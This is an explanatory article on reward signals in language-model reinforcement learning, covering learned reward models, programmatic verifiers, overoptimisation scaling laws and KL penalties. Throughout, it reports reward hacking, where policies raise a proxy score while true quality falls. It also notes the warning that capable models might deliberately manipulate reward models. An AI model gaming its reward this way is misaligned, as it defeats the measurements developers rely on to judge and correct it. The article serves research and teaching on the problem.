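# Learned reward models and deterministic, inspectable rewards in reinforcement learning

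## What is a reward signal, and how can it be produced?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number called the reward signal, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it can be viewed as a rule for choosing what to produce. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning late in training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow simple instructions.

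The reward can come from very different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of outputs and train a second neural network, the learned reward model, to predict a score for outputs that nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier decides whether each output counts as correct. The verifier is usually an ordinary program that compares a final answer with a known one or runs tests on code. The choice of source matters because the training algorithm works to increase whatever reward it receives and has no other information about what the developers want.

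### The training loop

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) breaks one pass of the loop into six stages, roughly as follows. The software picks a batch of prompts, such as maths problems. The policy then writes several complete outputs for each prompt. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. A reward function gives each finished output a number. The algorithm converts these numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output did than a baseline. It then computes a loss from the advantages and, in the last stage, changes the policy's weights to make the tokens of above-baseline outputs more probable and those of below-baseline outputs less probable. The changed policy writes the outputs for the next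 batch of prompts.

Scoring conveys very little information about an output. In the simplest setup, an output that may be thousands of tokens long receives a single number, with no explanation. Rewarding a correct derivation therefore also reinforces any clumsy sentence in it.

The baseline is where algorithms differ. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward a prompt will probably bring, and subtracts the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the second network and compares each output with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used groups of 16. If the outputs in a group earn rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the advantage of output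 i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's own rewards.

Suppose the policy answers a maths question four times and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the scores differ from it by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when k of N scores are 1 and the rest are 0, the standard deviation is the square root of (k/N)(1 − k/N), which is 0.5 here. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by N − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.87 instead.) The update makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with equal weight on each.

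Under this formula, if all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. In Verma's first serious run, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model never solved the task, so no group contained a difference in reward. The advantages depend only on how the rewards in a group compare with one another, so adding ten to every reward, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged.

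Rare successes, however, get a large push. With one right answer in sixteen, that answer has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses the effect as a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) on a prompt that the policy solves with probability p. The weight is 2 at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the four advantages above ±0.5. If the single "success" among sixteen is a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepted, plain GRPO gives it nearly four times the push that a right answer gets in an evenly split group.

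Training usually adds two limits on how far the policy can move, neither of which depends on where the scores come from. The update clips the change in each token's probability to a narrow band, typically about 20% in Verma's account, so that one batch cannot change the policy too much. Many setups also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference, normally the starting policy.

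### Scores from a trained network

For many tasks, nobody can write down what makes an output good, but people can often tell which of two outputs they prefer. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Scoring the response requires weighing clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no reference answer to compare it with. A learned reward model turns such preferences into a score.

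The standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, starts from pairs. For a prompt x the developers take two outputs, and an annotator marks one as chosen (y_c) and the other as rejected (y_r). They then take a language model and attach a small linear layer, the scalar head, which converts the network's internal representation of the text at its last token into one number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the annotator prefers y_c at

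P(y_c preferred) = exp(r(x, y_c)) / [exp(r(x, y_c)) + exp(r(x, y_r))] = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over all pairs. If the network gives both outputs the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If it puts the chosen output two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts it two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Each step shifts the network's weights so as to widen the gap in the direction of the label. According to Lambert, developers most often run through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

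The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, and adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. This doesn't harm GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. A bigger problem is that any feature that separates chosen from rejected outputs in the data can lower the loss, whether or not it is related to quality. If annotators happened to prefer longer answers, length becomes part of the score. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the chosen and rejected responses in their data comparable in length, but developers can only guard against features they have thought of.

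Learned reward models can also predict correctness instead of taste. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which are trained on solutions labeled right or wrong and estimate, at every token, the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Process reward models estimate the correctness of individual reasoning steps and are trained on steps labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. Both kinds are still networks, and their predictions can be wrong on outputs unlike those in the training data.

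### Scores from a written rule

Developers can write the scoring rule themselves when a task has a checkable result. The simplest programmatic checker is an answer matcher. Developers prompt the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, by convention a typeset box. The matcher extracts the answer with a short text-search pattern and compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

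A test suite does the same job for code. Lambert's example is a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs it and asserts that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Usually the reward is 1 only if every assertion holds, though some setups give credit in proportion to the tests passed. Many different programs can be correct. Lambert, whose team coined the term RLVR, recalls that they first planned to say "ground truth" rewards but chose "verifiable" because a checking function can verify outputs in domains that have many right answers.

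A simulator reward uses fixed rules to score the state of a simulated environment after the policy acts. A game score is a familiar example. Verma discusses software agents that fill in web forms, and recommends rewarding progress only when a check of the page's state confirms that the fields hold the correct values. Clicking the right button earns no reward by itself. The policy's output text affects the reward only through its effects on the environment.

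Model judges and rubrics lie between the trained network and the written rule. A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an output or pick the better of two. It needs no preference data for the task, and its instructions are in plain language, but a network still produces the verdict. Judges can also supply the labels for a learned reward model. For example, the preference pairs for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward came from another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, because judges tend to favour the response in a particular position. With a rubric, a person or a model writes a list of criteria for a particular task, a judge decides on each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the results.

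### One answer, scored in each way

Lambert's maths example illustrates the differences. The problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A sound solution lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them up and puts 77 in the box. A flawed solution lists 1, 2, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It wrongly includes 1 and 9 and omits 3 and 7, but the errors cancel, so this list also adds up to 77.

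The answer matcher gives both solutions a reward of 1. It would give 0 to a sound solution that ends with the unboxed words "seventy-seven". This is a false negative, which means the verifier rejects a correct output.

Using a test suite requires changing the question slightly, to ask for a function that sums the primes below any n. A function built on the faulty list passes the test at n = 20. It also passes at n = 10, because 1 + 2 + 5 + 9 and 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 both equal 17. It fails at n = 8, where it returns 8 instead of 17. Whether the suite catches the error depends on which inputs its writer chose.

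A simulator needs a state to score. For example, the state could be a worksheet with boxes numbered 1 to 19 that the policy can tick. A rule gives one point for each prime ticked and subtracts one for each non-prime ticked. The sound solution ticks only the eight primes and earns 8 points. The faulty one ticks six primes and two non-primes and earns 4.

A learned reward model might return 2.3 for the sound solution and 1.1 for the faulty one (the figures are invented). The gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that an annotator would prefer the sound solution. The model could also score the faulty solution higher, for instance if that solution had a tidier layout and annotators tended to prefer tidy solutions in the training data. We can only find out which solution scores higher by running the network on both.

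A model judge asked for a mark out of 10 and a reason might give the faulty solution 2 out of 10, noting that 9 is not a prime, or 9 out of 10, because the final number is right. A rubric could instead list four equally weighted criteria: the list contains exactly the primes, it leaves out 1, the addition is correct, and the final number is in a box. If the judge decides each criterion correctly, the sound solution gets 4 out of 4 and the faulty one 2 out of 4. Each criterion is easier to decide than an overall mark, and easier to dispute afterwards.

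The matcher's reward of 1 for the faulty solution is right if the developers want only correct final answers, but it is a false positive if they want sound reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the characteristic weakness of RLVR, which rewards the checkable final part of an output and ignores how the policy got there.

### Learned, repeatable, readable

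Reward models and programs can differ in three separate properties: whether the scoring rule is learned or written, whether it gives the same score twice on the same input, and whether a person can read it. People often conflate these by describing the contrast as one between noisy and deterministic scoring.

| Reward signal | Origin of the rule | Same score on a second run? | Can a person read the rule? |
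|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, frozen | Training on judgments | Yes, apart from small numerical effects | No |
| Model judge | A written prompt and a trained network | Not with random sampling; nearly, without it | The prompt, but not the judgment |
| Rubric with a model judge | Written criteria and a trained network | As for the judge | The criteria, but not the verdicts on them |
| Answer matcher | Written | Yes | Yes |
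| Test suite | Written | Usually; time limits and random test inputs can change the result | Yes, with effort if it is long |
| Simulator reward | Written | Yes, if the simulator's random seed is fixed | The scoring rule, yes; the simulator takes more work |

Verma lists repeatability as an advantage of programs, since they return the same score every time. A reward model does too once its training has stopped, because its weights are then fixed and the score is the result of a long but definite calculation. Small deviations do occur in practice. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gave different outputs for the same input when the batch size changed, even with random sampling off, and that fixing the batch size at 128 kept the results consistent. Such deviations are a nuisance for engineers but have little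 to do with whether a policy can exploit the reward. Programs have similar problems when a time limit decides whether a test passes on a busy machine.

Whether a reward is learned or hand-written does not fully determine how readable it is. A weighted sum of three features fitted to preference data is learned but fully readable, while a hand-written simulator with a hundred thousand lines of physics code is readable only in principle.

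A person can read an answer matcher's rule, but not a frozen reward model's. The matcher is a few lines of code, and anyone who reads them can see that it ignores all text outside the boxed answer, and so can predict its score for outputs that no policy has yet produced. The reward model's rule is spread over billions of weights. It gives the same output the same score every time, but no number of queries will tell someone how it will score a new kind of output, and training produces new kinds of outputs.

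### Reward hacking

The score used in training, called the proxy reward, stands in for the quality that developers care about, called the true reward. Reward hacking usually means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the true reward, or that reduce it. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and traces back to a work he wrote in 1975.

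Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J_1(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under reward function R_1, and J_2(π) for the same under R_2. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

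A proxy reward R_1 and a true reward R_2 are hackable if switching from some policy to another increases the expected return under R_1 but decreases it under R_2. Otherwise they are unhackable.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen under the proxy (1 against 0) but lower under the owner's values (1 against 2). If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so the proxy is safe even though it is incomplete.

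That second proxy is safe, however, only if the robot's choice of rooms is not random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to its owner, while one that always cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. This follows because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Language models sample their outputs at random, so by this standard practically every proxy one might train them on is hackable, whether a network or a program computes it. This includes the answer matcher. If the true reward is for sound solutions, a policy that always reasons soundly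 but miscopies the final number one time in ten averages 0.9 from the matcher, less than the 1 averaged by a policy that always boxes the right number after nonsensical reasoning.

The definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, even if training would never take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative definition that starts from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that no sensible designer would choose. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this second definition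 and describes it as the less strict of the two. The second definition is also closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training made the model worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the source of the reward is not the core of the problem, since human preferences, AI judges and programs all compress a rich objective into a score that captures less of it. The theorem supports them on whether exploits exist. But it does not quantify how much optimisation a policy needs before it reaches an exploit, or how much true reward is lost on the way, and two hackable proxies can differ enormously in both.

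## Why does training against a learned reward model eventually make results worse?

Developers train a learned reward model on comparisons between outputs similar to those the starting policy writes, so its scores are most accurate for outputs of that kind. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its outputs become less like the compared ones, so the reward model has to extrapolate and its errors tend to grow. The errors also stop cancelling out, because the training algorithm reinforces outputs with high scores whether they are good or just overrated.

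*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This does little harm while apologies are rare. But if a response that apologises scores higher than the others in its group, the update makes apologies more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. Eventually the policy may apologise in answers that call for no apology.

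### Noise shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it

Suppose an output has true reward X and the reward model adds an error Z, so that the proxy reward is X̂ = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, the expected true reward of an output with proxy reward x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

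If both averages are zero, the variance of the true reward is 1 and the variance of the noise is 0.25, then the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A proxy gain of 2 therefore corresponds to an expected true gain of 1.6, and the other 0.4 is expected to be noise. Similarly, students with the top marks in an exam do slightly worse on average in the next one because luck contributed to their first marks. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate.

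Regressional Goodhart can't explain a decline, because the fraction of any increase in proxy reward that carries over to expected true reward is always positive. If that fraction is 0.8, raising the proxy reward from 2 to 3 adds 0.8 to the expected true reward. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward would add 0.1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

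The true reward can fall only if the reward model's error depends on the kind of output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which this happens even though the error averages zero at every level of true quality. True quality has mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but its error on middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, has a standard deviation of 2. These values imply that outputs that score 2 have an average true quality of about 0.9, while outputs that score 4 average only about 0.3. Outputs with a true quality of 4 are so rare that nearly everything with that score is a mediocre output with a large positive error.

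Real reward models probably have systematic errors too. For example, a network that has learned to favour longer answers will keep favouring them past the length where extra words help. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to be the main cause of the declines they measured, although their experiments do not isolate it.

### The curve measured in 2022

Tracking a decline takes many measurements of the true reward, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, with the higher-scoring output in each pair marked as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion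 parameters against each proxy and measured the true reward with the gold model.

They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs without changing the policy's weights. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural) for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

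One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers according to a small proxy was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the winner was a definition of a pothole, which scored well with both models. Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d = √KL, and R(d) the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the curves that fitted were

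Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward improves at first, and β measures how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different forms on the data, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start of training.

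To find where reinforcement learning should stop, write its law as R(d) = αd − βd log d and set the derivative to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1 and d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* back in gives a gain of βd* at the peak. The gain is back at zero when log d = α/β, which makes d larger than d* by a factor of e and KL larger by a factor of e², or about 7.4. (For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/2β and the gain vanishes at twice that distance, or four times the KL.)

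With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, a KL of about 20.

| KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.14 | −0.84 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping anywhere between KL 5 and KL 50 gives at least about 85% of the maximum gain. However, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from KL 20 to KL 106. A developer without a gold model cannot estimate the coefficients, so it is hard for them to say in advance how much training is too much.

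### What moved the peak

In reinforcement learning, results peaked later and higher with larger reward models, because β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew while α stayed almost the same.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as much fresh data improved it substantially.

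Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two policies, both weak by today's standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this warning. It establishes conditions under which pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective provably ends in catastrophe if the system is capable enough, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

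Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL values can't be compared between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Developers can also retrain the reward model during the run, on fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs. If the run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage and the same coefficients throughout, the law becomes

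R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, four stages would raise the gain at KL 148 from zero to 6.8. This is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that every stage has as much room for improvement as the first. Wang and colleagues cite a later analysis by Wolf and co-workers, which found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but that the gains diminish with each round.

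### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the responses to a prompt as random draws whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL budget of K. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed

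σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In the minimum, the term involving K comes from two facts about selecting the best of n normal draws. The best draw lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it gives a KL of roughly log n. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest, so however hard the developer optimises, they can't use the data to identify anything better than the best relevant response among those 2M.

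More data therefore brings sharply diminishing returns. With σ = 1 and an illustrative p of 0.01, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 2.9 to 4.2 and the KL budget worth using from 4.1 nats to 8.7. Under Gao's law, developers read the stopping point off a fitted curve. Under the new law, the stopping point should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies less than one extra nat.

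Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that selection by the proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fit for the smallest proxy fell to about 95%, but the pattern remained.

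The paper used two optimisation methods, best-of-n and reweighting a fixed pool of responses to imitate what KL-penalised reinforcement learning would ideally produce. Neither method trained a policy, and a gold model again took the place of people. The paper lists policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

The mathematics of Aouad and colleagues also helps explain why results get worse instead of levelling off. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, they use an idealised proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about a response, it gets the average score. With this proxy, the average true gain always equals the average proxy gain, so extra optimisation doesn't improve results but doesn't worsen them either. An ordinary reward model lacks this property, and may give an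 unfamiliar output a very high score because of a superficial resemblance.

Several proposed remedies use pessimistic reward estimates. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and co-workers, in which a policy trained on the plain fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With several ordinary reward models, accuracy first rose and then fell as n increased. Accuracy was measured against known answers, so the decline doesn't depend on a gold model's scores. The paper's method subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each response's score before choosing the highest-scoring response.

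### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on a mathematical identity. If a policy maximises a reward r minus a KL penalty with coefficient λ, then, up to a constant for each prompt,

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference. The policy's own probabilities thus define an implicit reward, and DPO fits this reward to the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.

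In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether leaving out the reward model also removes overoptimisation. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models trained with loose penalties did best after seeing a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

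Gao's law for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as Gao's law. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

There is no separate reward model here for the policy to exploit, so the problem must come from the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate it with three possible responses and a dataset in which one annotator prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two responses equal probability. The policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each 1% and put the other 98% on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave the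 policy the same freedom over a vast number of them. Ordinary reward models have this problem too, since the comparisons don't determine what score an unseen output should get.

### Why a low error rate is no protection

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. This measures its errors on typical outputs, but optimisation moves the policy towards unusual ones. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of flawed output once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else correctly. The average error on the starting policy's outputs is then 0.00001 points, and a test set of 10,000 examples would almost certainly miss the flaw. Yet a policy that always writes this kind of output is only log 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats from the starting policy, which is closer than the peak in the table above.

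In experiments, too, a reward's accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward classified preferences and how good the policy was. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with generative reward models, which write out reasoning before scoring. Those that reasoned at length did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when policies were trained against them.

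### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

With the usual KL penalty, the policy maximises

E[proxy reward] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the one-in-a-million example, the flawed output dominates once 10/λ exceeds 13.8, so any λ above about 0.72 prevents this. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it would equally suppress an output that was just as rare but really was 10 points better.

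Experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022 are consistent with this. They found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL but had no measurable effect on the gold score at that KL. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, and in that respect it worked like early stopping. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues show that whether a KL penalty can fail altogether depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate, as with the sizes of financial gains and losses, and light-tailed otherwise, as with the normal distribution. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero.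 If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies achieve no more true reward on average than the starting policy. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

A policy can raise its average proxy reward while staying close to the original policy by producing outputs with very large reward-model errors a small fraction of the time. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 to one in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000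 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound.

They also tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the scores for tens of thousands of sampled texts looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart thus looks unlikely for those two models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences.

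Light-tailed errors that are independent of an answer's quality would not explain why the gold scores fell in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice, because features that earn undeserved reward, such as padding, often make the answer worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A programmatic checker that returns only 0 or 1 is bounded, though it can still accept wrong outputs. Developers could instead clip a learned reward to a fixed range, but Kwa and colleagues note that this distorts the objective when extreme values are real. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss and a ruinous one if both passed the limit.

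### How general the decline is

Optimising against a flawed proxy improves results and then makes them worse when the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation reaches later on, and a developer rarely knows beforehand whether they do. Wang and colleagues call overoptimisation a structural guarantee for any flawed scoring system, which is too strong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) claims only that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs, including best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the detailed analysis behind that claim allows four patterns, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement.

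Still, the same rise and fall in true quality has appeared in new settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports training runs in which a rubric supplied the reward and a separate benchmark measured true quality (HealthBench-Hard for the medical runs). In one medical run, both scores rose at first. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak.

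Training against a learned reward model can also make one kind of failure more common while overall task success rises. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this in robot policies trained on scores from a learned model that judges images, and uses the simulator's state to check what the robot actually did. A developer watching only the average true reward would have seen no decline and had no reason to stop training.

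## What happened when large training runs used learned rewards?

An early case of overoptimisation comes from OpenAI, where Stiennon and co-workers trained policies in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model had learned from human comparisons of summaries. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. At a KL divergence of 9 from the starting policy, the summary was a clear question that gave the writer's age and home city. At a divergence of 260, it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended in swearing. Human raters gave such text low scores even though the reward model scored it highly.

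Anyone reading that summary could tell that training had gone too far. In later runs the text stayed fluent, and developers noticed the damage only by measuring something other than the reward.

### DeepSeek-R1: programs for reasoning, networks for the rest

Guo and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they trained two large models, both built on a base model with 671 billion parameters. For the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all the rewards came from programs: an answer matcher for maths, test suites for code, and a check that the policy had put its reasoning inside the designated tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million scored outputs in total. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

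DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, either to score whole answers or to score single steps. Guo and colleagues explain that they had observed such models to be susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. The claim about computing power is plausible, because the reward model that DeepSeek later built for helpfulness has the same architecture as R1, so keeping it up to date would mean repeatedly training a second model of that size.

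A run this long would also have taken the policy far from any reward model's training data. R1-Zero's KL penalty was weak, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps to give the policy room to explore. The penalty therefore limited movement within each 400-step block but not over the whole run. The policy's distance from its starting point does not affect an answer matcher, which applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar derivations.

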